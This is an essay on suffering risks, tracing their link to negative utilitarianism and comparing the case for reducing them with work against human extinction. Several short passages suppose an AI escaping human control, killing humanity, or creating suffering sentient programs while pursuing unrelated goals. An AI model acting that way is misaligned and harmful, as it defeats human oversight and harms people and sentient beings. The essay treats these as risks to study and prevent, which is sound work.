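# The case for reducing suffering risks without negative utilitarianism

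## What suffering risks are, and why they were linked to negative utilitarianism

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. The idea developed within longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. If humanity or its machines settle other planets, the future may hold vastly more minds than have ever existed, so longtermists conclude that even small changes to its course could matter a great deal. Most of them have worried about human extinction, which would prevent that future, while people concerned about s-risks worry that it might happen and be horrible.

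Concern about suffering risks (s-risks) came largely from people who give suffering special moral weight. Critics tied this concern to negative utilitarianism, a family of theories that give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or that value only reducing suffering. Most philosophers reject these theories, in part because they seem to favour destroying the world. From about 2016, advocates argued that s-risks also matter on many other moral views, including those that weigh happiness and suffering equally.

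### Existential risks and s-risks

Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk to an audience new to the subject, started from the older concept of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined this as a risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Daniel then defined an s-risk as a risk of an outcome that would bring about "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. (His organisation changed the wording in 2019, to suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering.)

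He mapped both kinds of risk on two dimensions, scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. Torture for the rest of one's life is arguably worse than the crash, and the life of a hen in a battery cage may be so bad that it would be better not to bring her into existence. Extinction has a huge scope, because it affects every later generation, and it removes everything valuable. An s-risk has even greater scope and severity, since it could involve sentient beings throughout the universe and would bring about things worth avoiding as well as the loss of what is valuable.

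Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives the example of computer simulations so complex that the artificial individuals inside them can feel. Daniel adds that the first such beings might be "voiceless", unable to communicate in written language. Their makers could run them in very large numbers and cause them to suffer without ever noticing. If a civilisation spread through space and continued the practice, the total suffering could far exceed anything in Earth's history. This could happen without cruelty, and Daniel points out that most wars and factory farming also came about without evil intent. The example does require machines that can suffer. Not all philosophers agree that such machines are possible, though Daniel holds that most contemporary theories of mind allow for them in principle.

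Daniel first presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks and then qualified this. On a symmetric view, where a unit of happiness is as good as an equal unit of suffering is bad, a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness may be very good overall. Someone with that view might even regard it as humanity fulfilling its potential, although it would contain suffering on an astronomical scale. So an s-risk can come true without an existential catastrophe. The reverse is also possible, as in a painless extinction. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who has worked on s-risks, also describes the two categories as partly overlapping. Much of the later disagreement concerns mixed futures, because people can agree about the facts of such a future and still disagree about whether it is a disaster.

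Daniel spoke for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group within effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of helping others. FRI later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In its plans for 2020, FRI's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), described its mission as building a global community of researchers and professionals working to reduce s-risks. Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding co-founded a separate research group, the Center for Reducing Suffering. Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann* describes the group as working towards a future with less suffering for all sentient beings.

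The connection between these groups and a particular moral outlook has a basis in their own statements. In a passage of his talk that he updated in 2019, Daniel acknowledged that many people find it more important to ensure a flourishing future, and that FRI instead held to "suffering-focused ethics". That term covers much more than negative utilitarianism.

### The forms of negative utilitarianism

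In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to talk friends and acquaintances in effective altruism out of the theory. The Center for Reducing Suffering's hostile reply, *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, concedes that the essay seems to have been quite influential. Ord distinguished four forms of the theory and raised a different problem case for each.

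| Form | How happiness counts | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | It does not count; only suffering does | A utopia without suffering is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. Preventing this has no value. |
| Lexical | It counts, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight | One inhabitant of the utopia will prick a thumb on a rose thorn. If reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes would prevent the prick, it is a duty. |
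| Lexical threshold | It counts, but some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh | No quantity of happiness elsewhere could outweigh Auschwitz. |
| Weak | It counts, but for less than suffering | Everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If suffering weighs ten times as much, letting them do so is wrong. |

Many readers will find the Auschwitz verdict attractive, so Ord needed an argument against the threshold form. He imagines a long series of pains running from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, the product of those finite numbers is also finite, so a million people in agony are only finitely many times worse off than a million people with pinpricks. The same reasoning applies to going from a million pinpricks down to one. This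 form of the theory allows some amount of happiness to outweigh one pinprick, so adding more happiness in small steps must eventually outweigh the million agonies. A defender can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a jump somewhere: one of two almost identical pains is infinitely worse than the other, or one more pinprick makes an infinite difference, or there is a small improvement that no amount of happiness could supply. Ord finds all of these very unintuitive, but he grants that someone might accept one of them if pressed, which is a larger concession than he makes to the absolute and lexical forms.

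Ord's objection to the weak form concerns measurement, since happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of one matters exactly as much as a unit of the other, and the view becomes classical utilitarianism. Ord thinks the only coherent alternative is to measure each by what it contributes to a person's own wellbeing. But then, if suffering has more than double weight, the theory forbids accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness (5 × 2 = 10), even though everyone gains from the trade. With smaller weights, it forbids similar trades with different numbers.

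These objections differ in force, and a person can prioritise suffering without being open to any of them. Ord calls it "perfectly reasonable" to be a classical utilitarian who believes that, in many common cases, relieving suffering does more good than promoting happiness. Other people think we have a duty to prevent suffering but no comparable duty to create happiness, a view about obligations that need not require minimising total suffering. Others believe it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. Suffering-focused ethics includes all these views as well as negative utilitarianism. Ord notes that Arthur Schopenhauer, the contemporary philosopher David Benatar and the Buddhist tradition all strongly oppose suffering without endorsing negative utilitarianism.

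### The world-destruction objection

The best-known argument against negative utilitarianism comes from the paper that named it, R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). Smart was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed replacing the greatest happiness of the greatest number with the least avoidable suffering for all. Smart imagines a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will go through at least some suffering before they die. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none, so negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it, although nearly all of us would regard doing so as wicked.

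Popper had also asked for tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny, and Smart saw that his "benevolent world-exploder" might count as intolerant or tyrannical. He replied that these rules are justified by their consequences. Tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but the explosion would leave no one to suffer. According to Ord, Popper accepted that the conclusion would follow for anyone who made minimal suffering the test of right action, but said he had meant his principle only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

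The force of the objection depends on the form of negative utilitarianism. It applies to the absolute and lexical forms, since any realistic future contains at least a pinprick of suffering. It applies to the threshold form if the future will contain suffering beyond the threshold, which is hard to doubt over a long enough future. It applies to the weak form only if future suffering, once given extra weight, exceeds future happiness. A classical utilitarian who expected more suffering than happiness would face the same conclusion without giving suffering extra weight.

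Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, takes this objection much further. He traces it back before Smart to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance some evils. Hedenius's view resembles the threshold form of negative utilitarianism, so he may be a counterexample to Ord's remark that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson's main point concerns traditional utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that yields the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, perhaps sentient machines, for whom this sum would be slightly greater. Traditional utilitarianism then implies that the killing is right, even if Earth is already a paradise without suffering.

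In some cases, only traditional utilitarianism implies that one should kill and replace the present population. Suppose the present population's future would contain 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, while the replacements' future would contain 200 and 60. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 80 to 140, so a traditional utilitarian should kill and replace, but a negative utilitarian should refuse because suffering would triple.

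Knutsson argues that negative utilitarians can soften such results in the same ways traditional utilitarians do. One way is to argue that mass killing would hardly ever be the best act in practice. Negative utilitarians can point out that if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and that sentient life might evolve again even if all of it died. Artificial intelligence might be the most likely way to wipe out humanity, but it might also create vastly more beings that suffer. Both camps also have strong tactical reasons to respect other people's wishes. Another defence is to become firmly disposed against killing instead of calculating each time. Knutsson does not think this rescues either theory, since the killing would still be right in the special case.

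This is a strong reply to utilitarians. Someone who accepts that everyone may be killed and replaced for a small gain in happiness cannot reject the rival theory merely because it too can imply killing everyone. Knutsson is less convincing when he argues that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples are putting an injured animal out of its misery, shooting an attacker and fighting a war to prevent more violence. But death spares the animal its own pain, and the force in the other two cases is aimed at a threat, while most of the people whom Smart's ruler would kill are neither begging for release nor threatening anyone. His comparison also does not answer people who reject both theories because they think people have a right not to be killed. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Matti Häyry (2023) instead revised negative utilitarianism itself, basing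 it on the frustration of needs rather than on suffering, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

### Why the link was costly

Knutsson observes that, over six decades, talk of violent destruction has made the negative utilitarian look like "a dangerous fanatic". This made the link to negative utilitarianism a problem for people who wanted others to take s-risks seriously. Anyone who finds negative utilitarianism absurd and thinks only negative utilitarians would worry about s-risks can dismiss these risks without asking how likely they are or whether anything could be done about them.

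Such scorn was easy to find. Vinding (2022), in *The dismal dismissal of suffering-focused views*, quotes Rob Bensinger calling negative utilitarianism "transparently false/silly" and the philosopher Peter Singer calling it "hopeless". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described Benatar's philosophy as "monstrously toxic", having mistaken him for a negative utilitarian. Vinding is an advocate who looked for bad examples, so his quotations don't show how common the attitude was. They are also about moral theories, and none mentions s-risks. His only evidence that such remarks drive people away is an anecdote about an acquaintance who felt unwelcome at an introductory course on effective altruism after another participant mocked the view that it is wrong to have children. Still, several of the people he quotes had large audiences in the communities that s-risk researchers hoped to reach, and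 Miller's error shows how easily people could confuse one suffering-focused view with another.

Another concern was violence. A reader who came to believe that the future would be bad on balance might act on Smart's thought experiment. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote that they knew of no specific instance of such aggression but took the danger seriously. They expected that mistrust could deprive their community of donors, recruits and access to work on AI safety. Losing that access would have done the most damage. Daniel had named AI safety as a field where the same work could reduce both extinction risks and s-risks, so s-risk researchers needed the trust of colleagues whose main aim was to keep humanity alive.

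## The claim that every plausible moral view opposes suffering risks

The simplest way to win over colleagues with different values was to start from something they already believed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote that on many value systems, avoiding large quantities of suffering is "of utmost moral importance". The following year Daniel made a broader but weaker claim, that on all plausible value systems suffering is undesirable, other things being equal. His version leads to a short argument:

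1. On every plausible moral view, suffering is bad, other things being equal.
2. S-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale.
3. So everyone with a plausible moral view has a reason to prevent s-risks.

Nearly anyone can accept the first premise, because it leaves open how bad suffering is compared with the loss of happiness, knowledge or freedom. Althaus and Gloor's phrase does give suffering great weight, and they claimed it only for "many" value systems.

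People might use the argument to support any of these conclusions:

- S-risks are bad, other things being equal, so it would be good if someone reduced them.
- Reducing s-risks deserves some share of longtermists' money and work.
- Reducing s-risks is the best use of the next unit of money or work (the priority claim).

Agreement that suffering is bad supports only the claim that s-risks are bad. Everyone also agrees that it is bad when lightning kills a hiker, but it doesn't follow that donors should spend part of their charity budgets on preventing lightning deaths. A donor would first need to know how often lightning kills, whether anything would prevent those deaths and what else the money could do. The donor would also need a reason to divide the budget. Dividing it makes sense if each additional dollar does less good as the best project grows, or if several people with different values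 control the money. The claim that s-risks should be the priority requires more, since s-risk work must then do more good than every alternative.

### Limits of the agreement

Even the modest conclusion has exceptions. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and DiGiovanni notes in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that this intuition commonly goes beyond what rehabilitation or deterrence would require. For these people, deserved suffering may not be bad at all. Daniel's talk, transcribed as *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, refers more narrowly to "intense involuntary suffering", which excludes a marathon runner's pain but still includes a prisoner's. The exception probably makes little practical difference, because hardly anyone thinks that billions of simulated minds would deserve their pain. It could matter in one of DiGiovanni's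 scenarios, where a dictator with advanced technology inflicts extreme punishments on rule-breakers. A believer in retribution would object to those punishments only to the extent that they were disproportionate.

People can also agree that suffering is bad while disagreeing about whose suffering counts. Daniel told his audience that s-risks are about as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. When the talk circulated online, one reader mocked the comparison, and another explained that it would sound like an anticlimax to anyone who did not share effective altruists' concern for farmed animals. This disagreement is more serious than the one about punishment, because most of the scenarios that worry s-risk researchers involve artificial minds or animals, and someone who sincerely accepts the first premise may be thinking only of humans.

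### From the worst risks to the best thing to do

Daniel rejected the argument that people should prioritize preventing s-risks because s-risks are the worst risks and preventing the worst risks is the best thing to do. He had defined s-risks as having the greatest possible scope and severity, which makes them the worst risks by definition. But he thought the other premise was false on nearly any set of values, because a terrible risk can have no chance of happening or be impossible to prevent. Some people hold that preventing the worst outcomes has special moral importance. Daniel accepted that this principle would give them an extra reason to work on s-risks, but not a reason to work on a risk with zero probability. One online reader still suspected that the talk defined s-risks as the worst things possible and then concluded that people should work on them. Daniel had explicitly rejected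 that reasoning in the talk, but its title called s-risks "the worst existential risks", which made it easy to suspect him of it.

He therefore went on to ask how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can reduce them (tractability), and how many people are already trying (neglectedness).

Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less probable than human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. People judge probabilities partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they tend to underestimate events that have never happened. He named artificial sentience and superintelligent AI as two technologies that could make s-risks possible. A superintelligent system with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might run simulations containing sentient beings to learn about paperclip production. It might also create sentient worker programs whose pain guides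 their behaviour, much as pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. Competitors in a conflict may also cause suffering that none of them wants.

Daniel also denied that this was a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that one should obey religious commands however unlikely God's existence is. He said Pascal had no grounds for thinking his hell more probable than rival ones, whereas worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and knowledge of the world. This answers the objection that the probabilities are arbitrary. But if they were also tiny, the case for working on s-risks would depend mostly on the size of the stakes, as Pascal's wager does.

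Althaus and Gloor add that s-risks could come about in many different ways, so at least one may be fairly likely to occur even if each is improbable. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But the real routes are not independent, because several require artificial minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, all of those routes fail. The comparison with extinction is also doubtful for scenarios that begin with an uncontrolled AI, because they require further conditions, such as the AI creating minds that suffer, and each condition can only lower the probability. Daniel thought that few extra assumptions were needed, and his "voiceless" minds could suffer unnoticed without anyone losing control of an AI. DiGiovanni, by contrast, considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

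Daniel claimed only that reducing s-risks is "at least minimally tractable", partly because some existing work on AI safety already helps. He also gave toy examples of work aimed at s-risks in particular. If engineers could ensure that a superintelligent AI shut down by default after 1,000 years, this would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent any s-risk that lasted longer. Another example was ensuring that an AI that escaped human control at least created no sentient programs. On neglectedness, he knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that explicitly focused on s-risks. He inferred that good opportunities might remain, since researchers working on existential risks had not been looking for the best ways to reduce s-risks.

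Daniel concluded from this that s-risks "warrant at least some attention". He said he had not settled who should make reducing them their top priority, since that depended on people's ethical views as well as on the empirical questions. He expected some longtermists to keep working against extinction while others worked against s-risks. If his case succeeds, it therefore supports giving s-risks a share of resources, but it relies on empirical claims that agreement that suffering is bad cannot establish.

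An argument for the priority claim has to add further premises, and DiGiovanni's guide lists three on which such arguments have generally relied: people should focus on the long-term future and can predictably improve it; reducing intense suffering should be among their top priorities; and the most effective way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. The last premise is a testable replacement for Daniel's flawed one. Suppose the worst plausible future contains 1,000 units of suffering, the median future 10, and the best none. Moving from the worst future to the median prevents 990 units, while moving from the median to the best prevents only 10. A focus on worst cases then prevents more suffering unless the same effort is at least 99 times as likely to produce the smaller improvement. The answer could change if the worst case were less extreme or much less likely.

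The premise that people can predictably improve the long-term future faces a different objection, which philosophers call cluelessness. The distant effects of anything done today may be too uncertain to guide action. DiGiovanni's answer is to look for lasting states that the world could enter soon, such as control by an AI with fixed goals, and reduce the chance of the ones more prone to s-risks. This shortens the chain of predictions, but people still have to work out which states are more prone to s-risks.

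### Mixed futures

Agreement among moral views settles little, partly because a future can contain vast suffering and even more happiness. A member of Daniel's audience asked whether beings with very bad experiences might still prefer to exist. He replied that there would often be prudential reasons to respect such a preference, but that most people would choose an hour of sleep over an hour of torture. This makes it plausible that some experiences are worse than no experience, but it does not show how to judge a universe in which some beings are in torment and others flourish.

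The mixed universe that Daniel later described has three parts happiness to one part suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings and 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. How good these futures are depends on what they call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness a person thinks can outweigh a given amount of suffering. If the happiness and suffering are equally intense, the verdicts are as follows.

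| Units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering | One quarter suffering, three quarters happiness | 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings, 10<sup>35</sup> happy beings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a symmetric view) | Good overall | Good overall |
| 10 | Bad overall | Good overall |
| 1 trillion | Bad overall | Bad overall |
| No amount is enough | Bad overall | Bad overall |

On every one of these views, removing the suffering while leaving the happiness would make the future better. The argument from agreement relies only on this claim. But people with different exchange rates will disagree about how much the improvement matters compared with securing the future. On a symmetric view, if Daniel's universe contains 75 units of happiness and 25 of suffering, it is worth 50 units overall. Removing the suffering would add 25 units, half as much as the universe is worth. On a view where no happiness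 can outweigh suffering, the same universe is worse than an empty one.

Whether such a future is also an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential was. If humanity could never have done better than Daniel's universe, someone with a symmetric view need not call it a catastrophe. If a universe with 100 units of happiness and no suffering had been possible, ending up with 50 would mean losing half the attainable value, and that person might well call it a catastrophe. Althaus and Gloor's example avoids this difficulty because the future would have been better by only about two ten-billionths if their 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings had been happy. They accept that it falls short of humanity's potential only in a "rather weak sense".

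Whether a mixed future counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on how the term is defined. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) discusses whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value, the probability-weighted average of the values of possible futures. If the expected value of the future had been only 40 units, an event that led to Daniel's universe would raise it to 50. The event would not be a catastrophe under the expected-value definition, even though it would bring about suffering on a cosmic scale.

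### The changes of 2019

In his 2017 talk, Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks and did not mention the mixed universe. That example appears in the written version, in a passage he updated in June 2019 that also states his institute's commitment to suffering-focused ethics. The passage also makes a distinction that was less clear in the talk. Daniel wrote that all plausible views seem to agree that preventing the suffering in the mixed universe would be valuable, but that they might disagree about how important it is.

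The statement probably made the institute seem less representative of longtermists in general, but it did not weaken the argument. A reader with a symmetric view could still accept that s-risks are bad, and could now see that the institute's priorities rested on a further moral judgement the reader might not share.

The 2019 definition is harder to assess because its threshold depends on expected future suffering, while the original set a fixed threshold based on Earth's past suffering. Althaus and Gloor specify "action-relevant" suffering, since the suffering that people can influence may be only a small part of the total. An earlier abstract of their essay, preserved in a catalogue entry, referred simply to "astronomical quantities of suffering".

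The new definition could add some events to the category of s-risks and remove others. If all the suffering on Earth so far is one unit, an event that caused 1,000 units would be an s-risk on the original definition. But if people expected a billion units of suffering that they could influence, the event would amount to only a millionth of that and would hardly count on the new definition. If they expected only two units, an event that caused one unit would be an s-risk on the new definition but not on the original one. Oddly, an optimist who expects little suffering also has a lower threshold than a pessimist, and may have to call something an s-risk that the pessimist does not.

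The relative threshold is useful to researchers trying to prevent as much suffering as possible because it directs them to the largest part of the suffering they can affect. It probably made the idea less appealing to everyone else. A comparison with all the suffering in Earth's history needs no forecast, and people can understand it without having decided to minimise future suffering. The new one-sentence definition also dropped the word "severe", although Daniel kept it elsewhere. Without that word, an enormous number of mild discomforts might qualify, and many people who feel strongly about torture would not feel strongly about those.

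*Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki page last edited in April 2021, still used the original threshold and classed s-risks as existential risks. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* says people sometimes mistakenly treat one of these kinds of catastrophe as fitting entirely inside another.

### The comparison with extinction

In online discussion of the talk, one reader placed it within a long-standing trend of negative utilitarian ideas. Another replied that it was not specifically negative utilitarian, because classical utilitarians also think astronomical suffering is bad, and people need not be utilitarians to think so. A third agreed, but said that the community certainly did not generally accept that the risk needed to be taken seriously. Gloor, one of the argument's originators, was confident that s-risks mattered more than extinction risks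 only on values that give reducing suffering much more weight than promoting happiness. He said that he and Althaus had deliberately written their essay in a balanced way for this reason.

Advocates of work against extinction had their own argument from agreement, which some thought was better. *Existential risk as common cause* (2018), an online post, begins with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. Extinction would destroy all existing art and prevent any more from being made, so even this person has a reason to oppose it. The same reasoning works for almost any other good, and the post borrows a list of more than a hundred things that people might value for their own sake, such as adventure and wisdom. It calls work on s-risks "admirable and important" but says that this work lacks the "complete value-independence" of the argument about extinction.

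The argument about extinction applies to anyone who values something that depends on there being life, while the argument about s-risks applies only to people who agree that suffering is bad. Someone who values only art would lose nothing in a universe full of both masterpieces and misery. DiGiovanni argues that s-risks tend to occur in futures where typical human values have lost control, and in those futures art might disappear too. But that would give this person a reason to keep human values in control whether or not anyone suffered.

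The post's long list of exceptions shows that its own argument also depends partly on values. It exempts people who think life is bad on balance, nihilists, egoists, and those who put duties to people close to them above duties to any number of strangers. It also exempts people who believe in honouring a value rather than promoting it. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it tries to increase truth-telling in the world. Similarly, a person may believe that one must never cause suffering, but not that one must prevent it wherever it might occur. Apart from the people who think life is bad, most of these exceptions apply equally to the argument for preventing s-risks. The post also accepts that its argument shows only that preventing extinction is good. Showing that it is the most important thing to do would also require showing that extinction is fairly likely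 fairly soon and that people can do something about it.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument could be reversed by listing bad things instead of good ones. The author asked how many people treat the absence of such things as their main value. The commenter answered that people probably agree more about what is bad, such as suffering, cruelty and injustice, than about what is good, and that the question is then how to weigh them.

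DiGiovanni develops this into the strongest reply s-risk advocates have. Most moral views imply that severe suffering should be prevented, but they differ on what is positively valuable. The goods on the post's list cannot all flourish together, since they include both equality and racism, and both private and collective property. Human survival gives each of them a chance, but which ones the future contains will depend on which values gain power. A universe of simple, blissful minds could be ideal to someone who values only pleasure and worthless to an art lover, but neither would want a universe of torment. Preventing an s-risk therefore averts something that nearly all people consider bad, while preventing extinction makes possible goods that many people would not recognise as good.

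Even so, people can agree that something is bad and still give it less weight than something they disagree about. DiGiovanni accepts that under classical utilitarianism, and under some views that value several kinds of good, securing profoundly good lives can take priority over reducing s-risks if those risks are improbable enough.

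## When a symmetric view would put suffering risks first

DiGiovanni's concession leaves open how improbable s-risks would have to be before a classical utilitarian should prefer other work. The answer depends on several quantities that people can only guess, and an invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will take one of the forms below, valued according to a symmetric view.

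| Future | Probability if humanity survives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 60% | +100 |
| Middling | 35% | +5 |
| Worst | 5% | −100 |

Extinction is worth 0, and survival is worth 60 + 1.75 − 5 = 56.75 in expectation. Someone who prevents extinction cannot choose which future follows, so moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival gains 0.5675. Moving one point from the worst future to the middling one gains 1.05, because those futures are 105 units apart. S-risk work therefore does more expected good if it moves more than about 0.54 times as much probability per unit of effort as extinction work does (56.75 ÷ 105).

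This result doesn't require giving suffering extra weight. Preventing extinction secures a gamble that includes the worst future, while s-risk work replaces the worst future with something better. But the result depends heavily on the values assigned. If the worst future is worth −1,000, survival has an expected value of only 11.75, while turning the worst future into the middling one gains 1,005. S-risk work then has the higher expected value even if it shifts only about 1/85 as much probability as preventing extinction does. If the worst future is worth less than −1,235, survival has a negative expected value, and a symmetric view rates painless extinction as better than survival, the same conclusion for which critics had attacked negative utilitarianism.

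Unlike the worst future, a mixed future might contain 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. That unit may still far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, so the future can count as an s-risk. But a symmetric view values it at +98, and removing the suffering would add only 1.

| The 5% future | Value of survival | Gain from s-risk work | How much probability s-risk work must move, compared with extinction work |
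|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 56.75 | 105 | 0.54 times as much |
| −1,000 | 11.75 | 1,005 | 0.012 times as much |
| 99 happiness, 1 suffering | 66.65 | 1 | 67 times as much |

All three rows describe s-risks, but a person with a symmetric view would not give them equal priority. They would have strong reason to work on futures in which suffering predominates, and much less reason to work on futures in which suffering is a small part of something good.

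### Whether the future is good in expectation

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about the probabilities. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) concluded in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm in expectation. One approach they considered was to add up the welfare of the sentient beings now on Earth and extrapolate. The result depends on which beings are counted. DiGiovanni notes that human health and life satisfaction have risen, but that the number of land animals killed for meat each year also reached about 70 billion by 2020. Neither trend will necessarily last for millions of years.

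A common argument for optimism is that people are lazy rather than cruel. Farmers cage hens because it is cheap, and some shoppers pay extra for eggs from hens that were treated better, while hardly anyone would pay extra for hens to be treated worse. Better technology can make the cheap method painless, as it did when tractors replaced mules, and meat grown from cells might replace farmed animals in the same way. If this argument is right, future people will cause suffering only where it saves them effort, and those cases will become rarer.

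The history of farming also supplies a counterexample. Hens once had to go outside to get vitamin D, but after scientists discovered vitamins and learned to make them, farmers could keep the birds indoors for life. Something similar could happen with artificial minds if the easiest way to fill a game with convincing characters is to simulate ones that feel. DiGiovanni thinks this sort of s-risk is unlikely by default if digital workers that do not suffer are very easy to design, but that if they are difficult to design, some of the people or machines in charge may not bother. So unless painless methods will also be the convenient ones, the argument from laziness is no reason to think the 5% in the example is too high.

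In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) placed more weight on people who actively try to improve the world. He thought that even a relatively small amount of such deliberate effort would largely determine how good the world is, and that altruistic values would probably gain influence. He contrasted this with a story in which people who want good lives for themselves bargain with one another and so create a world that is good to live in.

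The bargaining story does little to reassure someone worried about s-risks, since the likely victims would be unable to bargain. This is true of chickens in factory farms, and it would be true of "voiceless" digital minds. The story about altruists is more reassuring, because a few people who cared about such minds could protect them if doing so took few resources. But it assumes that altruists will keep enough power to act, and values can spread because they help their holders survive and expand, whether or not they benefit anyone else. Altruists may also disagree about what to create. Some might fill other planets with wildlife because they value nature, and so reproduce the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals suffer on Earth.

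None of this yields a probability, but the example shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose an optimist gives the very good, middling and worst futures chances of 84%, 15% and 1%, while a pessimist gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The expected value of survival is then 83.75 for the optimist and 16.75 for the pessimist. To do as much good as extinction work, s-risk work has to shift 0.80 times as much probability on the optimist's estimates, and 0.16 times as much on the pessimist's.

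Even the optimist's figure is below 1, so a point of s-risk reduction is still worth at least as much to the optimist as a point of extinction-risk reduction. Optimism matters more because it leaves so few points of s-risk to remove. Eliminating the risk of the worst future would gain the optimist at most 1.05, about as much as cutting extinction risk by one and a quarter points, while the pessimist could gain up to 26.25.

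The value of 0 for extinction is doubtful too. Other intelligent beings might settle the same part of space after humans had gone, and an AI that killed everyone might settle it straight away. If there were an even chance of this and their future would be worth +20, extinction would be worth +10. Survival would then be worth only 46.75 more than extinction, and the threshold for s-risk work would fall from 0.54 to 0.45. If their future would instead be worth −20, extinction would be worth −10, survival would be worth 66.75 more, and the threshold would rise to 0.64. Someone who is pessimistic about what would replace humanity therefore has more reason to prevent extinction, even if they also expect little from humanity.

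### Whether pain can be more intense than pleasure

Setting the worst future at −100 and the best at +100 assumes that the same resources can produce as much suffering as happiness. A symmetric view does not require this assumption, because how much of each a mind or machine could produce is an empirical question. Someone with a symmetric view could therefore accept the figure of −1,000 for the worst future.

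Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that equality is the natural starting assumption. He imagined "hedonium", computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium", its counterpart for pain. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy and spent a nontrivial part of its resources on either would produce so much that the lives of humans and animals would hardly affect the total. For someone who values only pleasure and pain, the value of the future would then be roughly

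(energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*),

where *H* is the pleasure per unit of energy from hedonium and *D* is the pain per unit of energy from dolorium. Shulman expected *H* and *D* to be equal, since pleasure and pain make similar demands on a mind: both involve conscious reflection, memory and decision-making. If they are equal, the future is good as long as civilisation makes moderately more hedonium than dolorium, and he thought that even quite weak benevolence could achieve this.

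Human experience seems to count against Shulman's view, because the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures. He attributes this imbalance to evolution, since a deadly injury reduces an animal's chances to reproduce far more than a single mating increases them. An engineer trying to maximize pleasure would have no reason to keep the imbalance, because the engineer would not be designing for reproduction.

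In the comments on Shulman's post, a reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain but rarely pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain directly to certain nerves because local damage is easy to detect and useful to report, and that artificial minds need not be built the same way. The reader then considered minds that want the outside world to be a certain way. Satisfying them would require ordering the world, which takes more energy than leaving it disordered. This objection is good if happiness means getting what one wants, but much weaker if engineers can produce pleasure directly, as Shulman supposed.

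In a 2017 reply, Knutsson accepted that beings could feel more intense pleasure and pain than humans do, but criticized what Shulman had written about energy-efficiency, intensity and symmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering offers a deeper reason for doubt. If people mainly act to satisfy needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. On such a view, the best possible pleasure could not match the worst possible suffering. But anyone who accepts this view has given up the symmetric one, so this argument cannot show that people who still hold the symmetric view should put s-risks first.

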